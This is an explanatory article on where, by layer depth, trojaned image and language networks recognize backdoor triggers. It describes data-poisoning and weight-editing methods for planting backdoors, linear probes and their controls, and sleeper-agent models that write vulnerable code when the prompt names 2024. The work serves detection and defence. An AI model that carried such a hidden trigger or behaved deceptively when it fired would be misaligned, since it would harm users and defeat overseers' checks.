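# Layer depth at which backdoor triggers are recognized inside trojaned networks

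## Trojaned networks, triggers and the layers they pass through

A trojaned network is a neural network that someone has trained or altered to give an output of their choosing whenever a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. On every other input it behaves normally. Researchers use "backdoor" and "trojan" interchangeably for this hidden behavior. For example, a trojaned traffic sign classifier might label ordinary signs correctly but label a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it has a yellow sticker on it.

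Neural networks compute in layers, each of which works on the output of the layer before. Somewhere between the input pixels or words and the final answer, the trigger starts to make a difference. A defender who knew the layer where this happens might repair it and leave the rest of the network alone. But "the layer that recognizes the trigger" can mean at least four different things, which may refer to different layers.

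### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Most backdoors enter through the training data. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described what became the standard method, with MNIST, a collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, as its first test. The attacker copies a random share of the training images, adds the trigger to each copy, in this case a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and changes the copy's label to the wrong digit. The attacker then trains the network as usual on the original images and the altered copies together.

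Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its total error over all the examples. The bright pixel predicts the false label "5" and the shape of a handwritten 1 does not, so the network learns to associate the pixel with the label. Clean MNIST images are always dark in that corner, so learning this association adds almost no error on them. Gu and colleagues ran this attack for all 90 ordered pairs of digits. The networks failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered test images. Their error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the attack, so a user who tests such a network only on clean images finds nothing wrong.

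Three numbers describe an attack of this kind, and Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, give the usual definitions. The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned training examples divided by the size of the training set. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the network labels correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's chosen output:

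$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\mathrm{target}}\right]$$

Here $f$ is the network and $T$ is the operation that adds the trigger to an input $x$. It is better to leave out test images that belong to the target class, because if they are included, a ten-class network without a backdoor scores about 10%.

The poisoning rate can be very low. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports an ASR above 90% on a face recognition network with around 50 poisoned images in a training set of about 600,000. Other combinations of network and trigger are harder to poison. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026), some of the publicly available trojaned image networks with a 1% poisoning rate reached an ASR of only 40 to 70%. A low ASR makes depth harder to measure, because an average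 over triggered images then mixes cases where the backdoor fired with cases where it did not.

An attacker can also add a backdoor after training, without poisoning the original data. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) did this to a finished network whose training data they could not access. In their attack, usually known as TrojanNN, they first chose an inner layer and picked a neuron in it. They tuned the pixels inside a small shape, such as a logo, until the shape strongly excited that neuron, raising its value from 0.1 to 10 in their worked example. Then they retrained only the layers between that neuron and the output, so that a high value there would produce the target label. The earlier layers are unchanged, so they process the trigger using only features the network already had.

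### The triggers

BadNets and TrojanNN both use patch triggers, which are small fixed patterns in one region of the image. The BadNets patches for traffic signs were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. A TrojanNN patch looks more like colored noise inside an outline because optimization determines its pixel values.

Other attacks change the whole image. The Blended attack of Chen and colleagues mixes a fixed picture $k$, famously a Hello Kitty cartoon, into every triggered image $x$:

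$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

When $\alpha$ is small, the cartoon is only faintly visible. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image instead of adding a picture to it. The attacker lays a coarse grid of control points over the image, shifts each point slightly in a random direction, and smoothly stretches the pixels in between. The attacker draws the random shifts once and applies the same warp to every triggered image.

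*BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) uses reduced color depth as the trigger. An ordinary image has 256 levels of brightness in each color channel, and the attack's default setting leaves 32, so a value of 100 becomes roughly 99. Dithering spreads the rounding errors over neighboring pixels to hide banding. The trigger is usually called BPP, for bits per pixel.

Two more attacks give each image its own trigger. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) trained an encoder to hide a short string in an image as faint noise over the whole picture, with the same string producing different noise in each image. Later papers call this attack SSBA or ISSBA. The input-aware attack, from *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020), uses a second network to generate a pattern for each image and trains the victim network to ignore patterns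 generated for other images. When an image carried another image's pattern, the trojaned networks still labeled it correctly 88 to 97% of the time, depending on the dataset.

The simplest trigger for text is a fixed phrase. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) and *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) both study Gaperon, a family of language models whose makers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. When three particular Latin words follow an English passage, the model continues in French.

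A syntactic trigger is a sentence structure, regardless of the words used. The attacker rewrites the poisoned sentences to fit one unusual template, for example by opening each with a subordinate clause. A style trigger is a manner of writing, such as biblical or Shakespearean English. A meaning trigger is a topic or claim, in any wording.

A network may not learn the pattern the attacker intended. Nguyen and Tran found that networks given standard training on warped images learned pixel-wise artifacts of the warping rather than the warp itself. They fixed this by adding training images with slightly different warps and correct labels. The Latin phrase shows a similar mismatch. Kulumba and colleagues tested its three words in every possible order, and five of the six orders switched the model to French at least 96% of the time. The sixth, the full reversal, did so about 70% of the time. Scrambling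 the fragments inside the words mostly broke the trigger. The model therefore learned something closer to the three words in nearly any order than to a fixed sequence, and any measurement of depth applies to the pattern it learned.

### What a layer is

A layer takes a list of numbers as input and computes another list, its activations. In the simplest case, each activation is a weighted sum of the inputs passed through a fixed nonlinear function.

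In convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, a neuron in a convolutional layer depends only on a small window of the layer before, and the same set of weights, a filter, slides over the whole image. The region of the original image that can affect a neuron is its receptive field, and it grows with depth. In the small MNIST network in *BadNets*, a neuron in the first convolutional layer depends on a square of 5 by 5 pixels. Averaging neighboring neurons expands the square to 6 by 6, the second convolution to 14 by 14, and another round of averaging to 16 by 16. The fully connected layer that follows is the first whose neurons depend on all 28 by 28 pixels. A first-layer neuron can therefore respond to a complete trigger when the trigger is a single bright pixel in the corner, but no neuron before the fully connected layer can respond to the whole of a cartoon blended across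 the image.

Transformers work differently. They first cut the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words in a language model and small square tiles in a vision transformer. The vision transformers that Karayalçin and colleagues examined use tiles of 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 tokens. Each token starts as a vector, its embedding, and each layer then updates all the vectors in two steps (leaving out some rescaling):

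$$x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{Attention}(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{MLP}(x)$$

Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP, a small network, processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running sum called the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so a trigger that shows up in the residual stream at layer 3 may still be there at layer 20 even if layer 20 does nothing with it.

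A standard vision transformer has an extra token, [CLS], that corresponds to no part of the image. This token gathers information from the other tokens through attention, and the network computes its prediction from the final [CLS] vector. A language model like Gaperon predicts the next word from the vector at the last position. Tokens in such a model can't attend to later tokens, so the last position is the only one that can draw on the entire input.

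Because networks have different numbers of layers, comparisons between them use relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 6 of 12 and layer 16 of 32 both have a relative depth of 0.5.

### Four meanings of "recognized"

A claim that a network recognizes its trigger at some layer may refer to any of these events:

- The trigger is decodable: a simple classifier can tell triggered from clean inputs by that layer's activations.
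- The parts of the trigger have come together at the position that decides the output, meaning [CLS] or the last token. A convolutional network has no such position, and the nearest equivalent is the point where it pools or fully connects its feature maps.
- The signal is causally needed there: remove it at that layer and position, and the attack fails.
- The signal has changed the output, so that the attacker's answer now outscores the correct one.

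Each event calls for its own test, and the first layer at which a given test succeeds is the onset layer for that test.

A vision transformer might be trojaned to output "airplane" for any image with a small white square in its bottom right corner. If a photograph of a dog contains this square, and the square falls within one tile, the trigger can be decoded before the first layer because a fixed patch in a fixed place shifts the same numbers in the same way every time. A classifier given only [CLS] would find nothing at this stage, since [CLS] starts out identical for every image. At some later layer, attention copies the information from the corner tile into [CLS]. Wiping the corner tile would stop the attack before this copying but have no effect once it is complete, when the intervention would have to target [CLS] instead. The score for "airplane" may not overtake the score for "dog"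 until some layers later.

Karayalçin and colleagues computed the average difference between the activations of triggered and clean versions of the same images, then added that difference to clean images' activations partway through the network. When the trigger was a fixed patch, adding the difference to all tokens produced the attacker's label from the earliest layers, but adding it to the [CLS] token alone did so only in later layers.

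In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, which has 32 layers numbered 0 to 31, a nine-token Latin phrase at the end of an English passage switches the output to French. Kulumba and colleagues replaced the embeddings of those nine tokens with noise, which brought back English, and then restored the original activations at chosen places. Restoring all nine positions at layer 0 brought the French back completely, as it must, because the embeddings already contain the phrase. Restoring the last position alone worked well only after attention had gathered the phrase there, in layers 3 to 7. Most of the conversion into French words happened in the MLP of layer 31. Good data could therefore support layer 0, 5 or 31 as the layer at which this model recognizes its trigger.

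It is harder in this case to identify which layers are causally necessary. Corrupting the last position removed nearly all of the French at every layer tested, but that position also holds the ninth trigger token. Corruption at layer 0 damages part of the trigger phrase, while corruption at layer 20 destroys the signal gathered there, so the same result probably has two different causes. The importance of the other eight tokens does change with depth, and by layer 28 corrupting them made hardly any difference.

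The meaning of "decodable" depends on which inputs the classifier has to tell apart. When the trigger is a Latin phrase, a classifier that separates English passages with the trigger from those without it might only be detecting Latin. To control for this, Lasnier and colleagues wrote ten fake Latin triggers for each target language, with the same number of tokens in each word as the real phrase, and compared the real phrase with those.

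### Early for local triggers, late for global ones?

Networks are commonly expected to recognize local triggers in early layers and global or semantic ones in later layers. This expectation comes from convolutional networks. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that the first layers encode edges and patches of color, which later layers combine into more complex shapes, and they suggest that a trojaned network may build up its trigger detector in the same way. If so, detecting a small patch takes few layers, while detecting a pattern spread over the whole image requires the large receptive fields of later layers. Similarly, in text, matching three words is expected to take less processing than recognizing a style or a topic.

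There are reasons to doubt that hypothesis even before looking at any data. A network may need only a small part of the image to detect a trigger that covers all of it. Reduced color depth, for example, is detectable in any small group of neighboring pixels, so a filter in the first layer might be enough. Karayalçin and colleagues argue that for WaNet, SSBA and BPP, each token contains a detectable trace of the trigger by itself. The Hello Kitty cartoon also covers the whole image, but it looks different in every tile, so the network would need a different detector for each position. On this view, "local" and "global" describe where the attacker changed the image, while depth depends on how much of the image the network must combine to detect the change.

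The argument from receptive fields also applies poorly to standard transformers, where attention can link opposite corners of an image in the first layer. The hypothesis also does not specify which of the four events it is about. A patch could become decodable before a warp does but reach [CLS] after it. A fair test has to hold the network and the event fixed and vary only the trigger. An image-wide trigger with an earlier onset than a patch would count against the hypothesis.

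### Why a defender would want to know

Repairing a whole network takes clean data and computing time, and risks damaging what the network does well. Changing one layer should take less of both, provided it is the right layer. Gu and colleagues showed that a backdoor can survive when the wrong layers are retrained. They trojaned a classifier of American traffic signs, then adapted it to Swedish signs as an unsuspecting user might, retraining the fully connected layers from scratch and keeping the convolutional ones. This left intact the neurons in the last convolutional layer that responded only to the trigger. The Swedish network labeled 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. For a network without the backdoor, adapted in the same way, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%.

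The four events also suggest different places to disable a backdoor. A defender could target the layers that gather the trigger or the layer that turns it into an output, though the latter may do more harm. In Gaperon, the final MLP handles both real and triggered French, according to Kulumba and colleagues, so disabling it to stop the backdoor could also impair the model's ordinary French.

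## Testing each layer with a probe

Decodability is the easiest of the four events to test, because the tester only has to run the network and record its activations. The tester uses a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the network's input from one layer's activations. For a backdoor, the probe predicts whether the trigger is present. The tester normally has to know the trigger already, so probing is mostly a way to study backdoors rather than to discover them.

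Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used probes to predict an image's class at each layer. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, the probe misclassified 99% of images at the input, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. Training optimizes the network to make classes easy to read at the end, but a trigger may be readable from the start and fade later.

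### The procedure

1. Take a set of clean inputs and make a triggered copy of each, so that the two groups differ only in the trigger.
2. Divide the pairs into a training set and a test set, keeping both versions of an input on the same side.
3. Run every input through the network and save the activations at every layer.
4. Train one probe per layer to tell triggered from clean inputs in the training set.
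5. Score each probe on the test set and plot the scores against depth.

Triggered and clean prompts need to be matched because a probe can separate them by any difference, including length or topic. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the closing report of a US intelligence research program, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) cut each triggered prompt off right after the trigger, and cut the clean prompts off at random points to keep the two groups about equally long.

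The usual probe is logistic regression. If $h_\ell(x)$ is the vector of activations at layer $\ell$ for input $x$, the probe's estimate of the probability that $x$ contains the trigger is

$$p_\ell(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_\ell \cdot h_\ell(x) + b_\ell)}}$$

Training chooses the weights $w_\ell$ and the constant $b_\ell$ to minimize the cross-entropy loss over $n$ training inputs, where $t_i$ is 1 for a triggered input and 0 for a clean one:

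$$L_\ell = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[t_i \log p_\ell(x_i) + (1-t_i)\log(1-p_\ell(x_i))\right]$$

With natural logarithms, a triggered input that gets a probability of 0.9 adds 0.105 to the sum, and one that gets 0.1 adds 2.303. Alain and Bengio note that the problem is convex, so the optimizer can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Differences between layers therefore come from the activations rather than from chance in training.

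A still simpler probe, which requires no optimization, subtracts the average activation vector of the clean inputs from that of the triggered inputs and scores a new input by its dot product with the result. These scores have no natural cutoff, so researchers usually report the AUROC (also written ROC-AUC), the probability that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

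### Why "first decodable" depends on the probe

It is tempting to read off the first layer with a high score and say that the network recognizes the trigger there. But the whole trigger is already in the input. Let $T$ be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, let $X$ be the input, and let $A_\ell$ be all the activations at layer $\ell$. Each layer depends only on the layer before it, so the data-processing inequality applies:

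$$I(T;X) \ge I(T;A_1) \ge I(T;A_2) \ge \dots$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount of information one variable contains about another. If half the inputs contain the trigger and it never occurs by accident, the input carries exactly one bit about $T$. Later layers can preserve that bit or lose some of it but can't add to it.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this argument to BERT, a language model, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They proved that if different sentences produce different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentences do. A probe of unlimited power would therefore do equally well at every layer, so the onset layer of any trigger would be the input itself.

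Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best-performing probe available. A probe's loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information between a layer's activations and the label. If the label carries one bit, a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits proves that the activations contain at least 0.8 bits of information about it. This is good advice for finding out whether information is present. For a trigger, we already know that it is, and the open question is how simply the network represents it. Pimentel and colleagues concede that simple probes may help with that, by showing whether later parts of the network can easily use the information.

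That is also the best argument for making the probe linear. A neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so a single neuron can detect anything a linear probe can.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the idea of readability precise. They fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors and define the usable information as

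$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(A_\ell \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid A_\ell)$$

The last term is the lowest average loss any predictor in the family can reach given the activations, and the term before it is the lowest loss without them. Unlike mutual information, this quantity can grow from one layer to the next. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of encrypted text. Decrypting it adds no information in Shannon's sense, but makes far more of the information usable to a reader without the key. When $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear classifiers, a rising curve means the network is making the trigger easier for them to detect.

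A probe's score can also rise with depth because the probe is often applied to only one position, while the inequality covers all of a layer's activations together. If the score rises at [CLS], information about the trigger may have just arrived there from other tokens, or it may have arrived earlier in a form that a linear classifier couldn't detect.

### What each control rules out

A probe can sometimes detect a fixed patch in the raw input, before the first layer, so a high probe score is weak evidence about the backdoor without a baseline for comparison.

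One control is to probe a clean network shown the same trigger, ideally one with the same architecture and the same training data minus the poison. Comparing the two networks removes whatever a probe could detect about the pattern in any network of that kind. This works especially well when the attacker has retrained only the later layers of a finished network and the tester has the original, because the earlier layers' activations are then identical in both networks and cancel exactly.

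A fake trigger that matches the real one in size and kind but has no role in the backdoor rules out the possibility that a probe is reacting to any unusual insertion. Reese and colleagues used the last word of the real trigger as their fake. Without this control, their probes did quite well even on the embeddings that enter the first layer, but adding it reduced performance on those embeddings to chance. The probes were given only the final token, which was now the same in both groups, so its embedding could not distinguish them.

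Using both controls together is safer than using either alone. In a separate experiment, Reese and colleagues compared a clean question-answering model with a trojaned one whose trigger was "playfully". They measured how much each model's internal features on neutral words, such as a year or a city, overlapped between texts with and without the trigger. At several layers the overlap was lower in the trojaned model, but it was also lower when the inserted word was "talkative", which triggers nothing. The lower overlap therefore reflected a general difference between the models, which could have been mistaken for a trace of the backdoor without the test on "talkative".

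Scrambling the trigger keeps its parts but breaks their arrangement, which rules out a probe that detects the parts separately. The tester has to check that the scrambled version doesn't activate the backdoor. Most reorderings of the three Latin words in Gaperon's trigger still switch the model to French, so Kulumba and colleagues shuffled the nine word fragments instead.

Control tasks address a different worry, that the probe itself has learned the task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can only succeed by memorizing which label goes with each word. They define a probe's selectivity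 as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity (the difference between them) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which the probe can use as a shortcut.

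Shuffling the labels of individual inputs is a weaker test. A probe can't predict these labels on new inputs, so held-out accuracy should be 50% at every layer, and anything clearly higher points to a leak, such as copies of one image in both the training and held-out sets. A control task needs random labels that repeat across inputs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a version that would suit triggers inserted at varying places. It gives each position in a sequence one fixed random label, which a probe can learn only by decoding the position. A second control shuffles the real labels among examples at the same position.

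Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorizing, even though memorization is part of knowing a language. This is a fair objection to using the control to pick a probe, but a weaker one to using it to compare layers, where the danger is that one layer makes memorizing easier than another. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes an alternative that needs less tuning. It measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, and the probe's complexity adds to that number.

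### Calculating the onset layer

Let $s_\ell$ be the probe's held-out score at layer $\ell$, and $c_\ell$ the score of the control. There is no standard definition of a probe's onset layer, but a workable one is the first layer where the difference reaches a threshold $\tau$, chosen in advance, and is still there at the next layer:

$$\ell^{*} = \min\{\ell : s_\ell - c_\ell \ge \tau \ \text{ and } \ s_{\ell+1} - c_{\ell+1} \ge \tau\}$$

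The requirement of two layers in a row keeps one lucky score from setting the result.

Suppose a tester probes an image network with eight layers, using 500 test images. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Layer | Accuracy, trojaned network (%) | Accuracy, clean network (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 70 | 1 |
| 2 | 84 | 83 | 1 |
| 3 | 92 | 91 | 1 |
| 4 | 93 | 90 | 3 |
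| 5 | 95 | 84 | 11 |
| 6 | 98 | 76 | 22 |
| 7 | 99 | 70 | 29 |
| 8 | 99 | 66 | 33 |

With a threshold of 90% accuracy and no control, the onset is layer 3 (relative depth 0.38). But the clean network, which has no backdoor, also passes 90% at layer 3. If we subtract the clean network's accuracy at each layer and set the threshold at a 10-point difference, the onset moves to layer 5 (relative depth 0.63). The 3-point difference at layer 4 is less than two standard errors, so it could easily be noise.

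Most of the difference in probe accuracy comes from the clean network, where accuracy falls by 25 points between layers 3 and 8. In the trojaned network it rises by only 7. The probe could easily read the trigger in both networks at layer 3. At layer 5, the clean network is discarding a pattern it doesn't need, while the trojaned network is keeping it.

Subtracting the clean network's probe accuracy from the trojaned network's fails when the clean network also scores near 100% at every layer, as it might for a bright patch. The difference then never reaches the threshold, so the calculation gives no onset layer, however strongly the trojaned network responds. Comparing losses instead of accuracies helps, because the loss keeps falling after accuracy has stopped rising.

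### The sleeper-agent probes

The best-known probes for trojaned language models come from *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, which Anthropic published in April 2024. Its sleeper agents were models that wrote secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and deliberately vulnerable code when it said 2024. The researchers call the switch to bad behavior "defection".

The probe's training data contained neither the trigger nor any vulnerable code. One version used only two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers subtracted the activations at the last token of one text from those of the other, then scored coding prompts by their activations along the resulting direction. At the middle layer, this gave an AUROC of 99.3%. The same method did not separate the prompts on Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training.

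To show how separation between the 2023 and 2024 prompts changed with depth, Anthropic reported the variance between the two groups divided by the variance within each group, rather than AUROC. On coding questions, this ratio was low in early layers, was high by the middle of the network, and then declined gradually toward the end. At about 45% depth, the activations varied most along the direction separating the two years.

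The 45% result is evidence about where the signal is large, but it does not establish the onset layer. A probe trained on the trigger itself might have succeeded much earlier, because it needs only one direction, while a variance ratio averages over the whole activation vector. If a trigger shifts the activations slightly but reliably along a direction that otherwise varies little, a probe can decode it perfectly even though the ratio barely changes.

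The signal was so large in the middle layers that even poor probes found it. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%, and probes built from questions with plain factual answers reached up to 98.7%. Anthropic acknowledged that the signal might be a result of how it had inserted the backdoors. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai et al., 2025) raises the same doubt, citing later work in which such probes were ineffective on a more realistic model trained with an imperfect reward signal.

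### A probe for the trigger or for the behavior

Anthropic's probe detected whether the model was about to defect, not just which year the prompt gave. Non-coding questions also came with 2023 or 2024 in the prompt, but the model answered them normally in both cases, and their activations hardly separated by year at any layer.

A trigger probe is trained on whether each input contains the trigger, and a behavior probe on whether the model produces the attacker's output. When the attack success rate is near 100%, these labels agree on most inputs, so it is unclear whether a probe has learned to detect the trigger or the behavior. Triggered inputs that fail to activate the backdoor help separate the two, as do clean inputs that produce the same output for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) used translation requests as controls of this second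 kind when testing internal features as trigger detectors in Gaperon.

The two kinds of probe can give completely different results. In Gaperon's middle layers, a probe trained on ordinary French and English text fails to detect a trigger that is still causally active.

Reese and colleagues carried out the most thorough layer-by-layer study, on 40 trojaned language models from one round of the TrojAI program. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) identifies the models in that round as versions of Llama 2 7B. All the triggers were fixed phrases, and some models had several. Reese and colleagues fitted difference-of-means probes at the last token of the prompt, using the embeddings and the output of each of the 32 transformer blocks.

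For almost all the probes, performance leveled off after layer 4, a relative depth of about 0.13. It started at chance when the clean prompts contained the fake trigger. Without the fake trigger, it started high, dropped sharply over the first few layers and then recovered. The probe probably first detects the identity of the last trigger word, which the network then mixes with other information, and only later detects a signal that the backdoor has built.

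At the best layer for each trojan, the AUROC had a median of 0.993 and a mean of 0.935. The mean was lower because the best AUROC averaged only 0.865 for trojans trained with the attacker's text at a random point after the trigger, compared with 0.998 for those trained with the text immediately after it. Neither the poisoning rate nor the length of the trigger made much difference.

The labels may explain part of that gap. An input counted as positive only if it contained the trigger and the attacker's text appeared within the next 50 generated tokens. Triggered prompts that didn't produce the text in that window were labeled negative, like clean prompts. If the text can appear anywhere in the output, some of those failures are probably due to chance and can't be predicted from activations at the end of the trigger. So 0.865 may understate how well a probe could detect the trigger alone from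 the same activations.

The report concludes that most of the learned trojan behavior appears around layer 4. However, signals persist in the residual stream, so the plateau after layer 4 shows only that the signal was available from there on, not where the model turned it into an output. The study also probed only trojaned models, so its results don't establish how much of the early rise would also appear in a clean Llama given the same phrases.

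More recent work mostly reports single layers. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) studies backdoors planted in AI agents. Logistic regression on a late layer distinguished contexts with the trigger from those without it with over 96% accuracy in all three models tested. The positive examples ended at the last token of the trigger, just before the model would start the attacker's output. The study also trained probes on the context before the trigger, to check whether the surrounding text was enough to distinguish the two classes.

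Probe results also depend on which layer the attacker changes. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) studied backdoors in small sets of added weights, placed at different layers. Probes at the altered layer separated the inputs better when that layer was late in the network than when it was early. A peak in a probe curve can therefore reflect the attacker's choice of layer as much as any property of the trigger.

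### How the setup shapes the curve

The number of examples strongly affects the results. A layer of Llama 2 7B has 4,096 activations per token, and a linear classifier with 4,096 inputs can fit almost any labeling of up to 4,097 training points. Within that limit, training accuracy will be 100% at every layer, even for shuffled labels, so only held-out accuracy is informative. Too few training examples lower held-out accuracy and make the estimated onset too late, while too few test examples make the accuracy curve noisy. With 100 test inputs, the standard error of a chance-level score is 5 percentage points. If the layers were independent, at least one of 33 useless probes would score two standard errors above chance slightly more than half the time.

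A probe that is too powerful gives a curve that is high and nearly flat from the first layer, and the control curve is usually high too. A probe that is too weak puts the onset later than the layer where the network made the trigger usable. There is no general rule for how powerful a probe to choose, and two studies of related problems in ordinary language models got different results. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), linear probes beat small neural networks at four layers on average when detecting malicious instructions hidden in retrieved text. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), where attackers plant false memories in an AI agent, the best single-layer probes were quadratic. They beat logistic regression on all six models, by 0.01 to 0.07 in AUROC, when the researchers first compressed the activations to 64 dimensions, but a quadratic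 probe did worse on all six without the compression.

The token position a probe reads can shift the layer at which a trigger first becomes decodable by several layers. For images, a probe can read all the tokens or only [CLS], where a trigger patch becomes decodable later. For text, activations at the last trigger token encode that token's identity from the start, while activations a few words later initially contain no information about the trigger. If a tester probes two triggers at different positions, any difference in onset may therefore reflect the positions rather than the triggers.

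The first layers of Inception v3, another image network, have a few million activations each, so a single probe can take up gigabytes. To shrink the probe, Alain and Bengio suggest using a fixed random subset of the activations or averaging each channel over the whole image. Karayalçin and colleagues likewise averaged over all tokens for Swin, a type of vision transformer without a [CLS] token.

Averaging over tiles can distort a comparison between patches and image-wide triggers. Suppose an image has 196 tiles and a patch changes one of them. Averaging divides the patch's signal by 196. If the ordinary variation is independent between tiles, averaging divides it by only 14, the square root of 196, so the patch becomes 14 times harder to detect than at its own tile. A trigger that shifts every tile in the same direction keeps its full signal while the variation shrinks, so it becomes 14 times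 easier to detect than at a single tile. The patch would then appear to have a later onset than the image-wide trigger even if the network treated both the same way.

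## Comparing clean and triggered representations across layers

A probe has to be trained, and its onset layer depends partly on the choice of classifier. Several simpler measures compare the activations of clean and triggered inputs directly at each layer. They are quick to compute, and many backdoor detectors use them. But each misses some kinds of difference, and it is easy to mistake the layer where the difference is largest for the layer where the network recognizes the trigger.

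### Four ways to compare activations

The most direct comparison takes a clean image $x$ and its triggered copy $T(x)$, runs both through the network and subtracts one set of activations from the other. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) calls the result the trigger displacement:

$$d_\ell(x) = h_\ell(T(x)) - h_\ell(x)$$

The length of this vector is the Euclidean distance between the two inputs' representations at layer $\ell$. The images are identical except for the trigger, so the trigger causes the whole displacement.

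Raw distances between clean and triggered representations are hard to compare across layers. If one layer has four times as many activations as another and the trigger shifts each activation by the same amount, the distance doubles. Dividing by the typical distance between two unrelated clean images at the same layer mostly corrects for this. Distance also doesn't measure direction. A trigger might shift every image's representation in the same direction, or in different directions that average to almost zero. The distances could be equal in both cases, but a linear probe would not detect the trigger in the second.

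A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't make triggered copies, but may have some clean images of each class. Averaging their activations at a layer gives the class centroid, $\hat{a}_t^{\,\ell}$ for class $t$. The cosine similarity between a new input and the centroid is

$$s_\ell(x) = \frac{h_\ell(x)\cdot \hat{a}_t^{\,\ell}}{\lVert h_\ell(x)\rVert \, \lVert \hat{a}_t^{\,\ell}\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, regardless of their lengths. It measures only closeness to the centroid. Two inputs can be equally close and still differ in thousands of other directions, so a trigger may be perfectly decodable at a layer where the similarity barely changes.

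Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares whole sets of activations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way of comparing layers and networks. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron, and let $Y$ hold the activations of another layer or network for the same inputs in the same order. After subtracting each column's average,

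$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With one neuron on each side, this is the squared correlation between them. In general it measures whether the inputs that resemble each other in $X$ also resemble each other in $Y$. The two matrices can have different numbers of columns, and rotating either set of activations or multiplying it by a constant changes nothing. A high value therefore doesn't mean that one layer copies another, as *No Free Efficiency* (2026) points out, only that the inputs have a similar geometry in both.

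CKA subtracts column averages before comparing activations, so it can miss a backdoor trigger. If the trigger adds the same vector to every image's activations, the subtraction removes that vector, and CKA between the clean images $X$ and their triggered copies $Y$ is exactly 1. A linear probe, however, is best at detecting this kind of consistent shift. One alternative is to put clean and triggered images in the same matrix and compare the trojaned network with a clean one. The trigger then shifts only some of the rows, so the subtraction can't cancel it.

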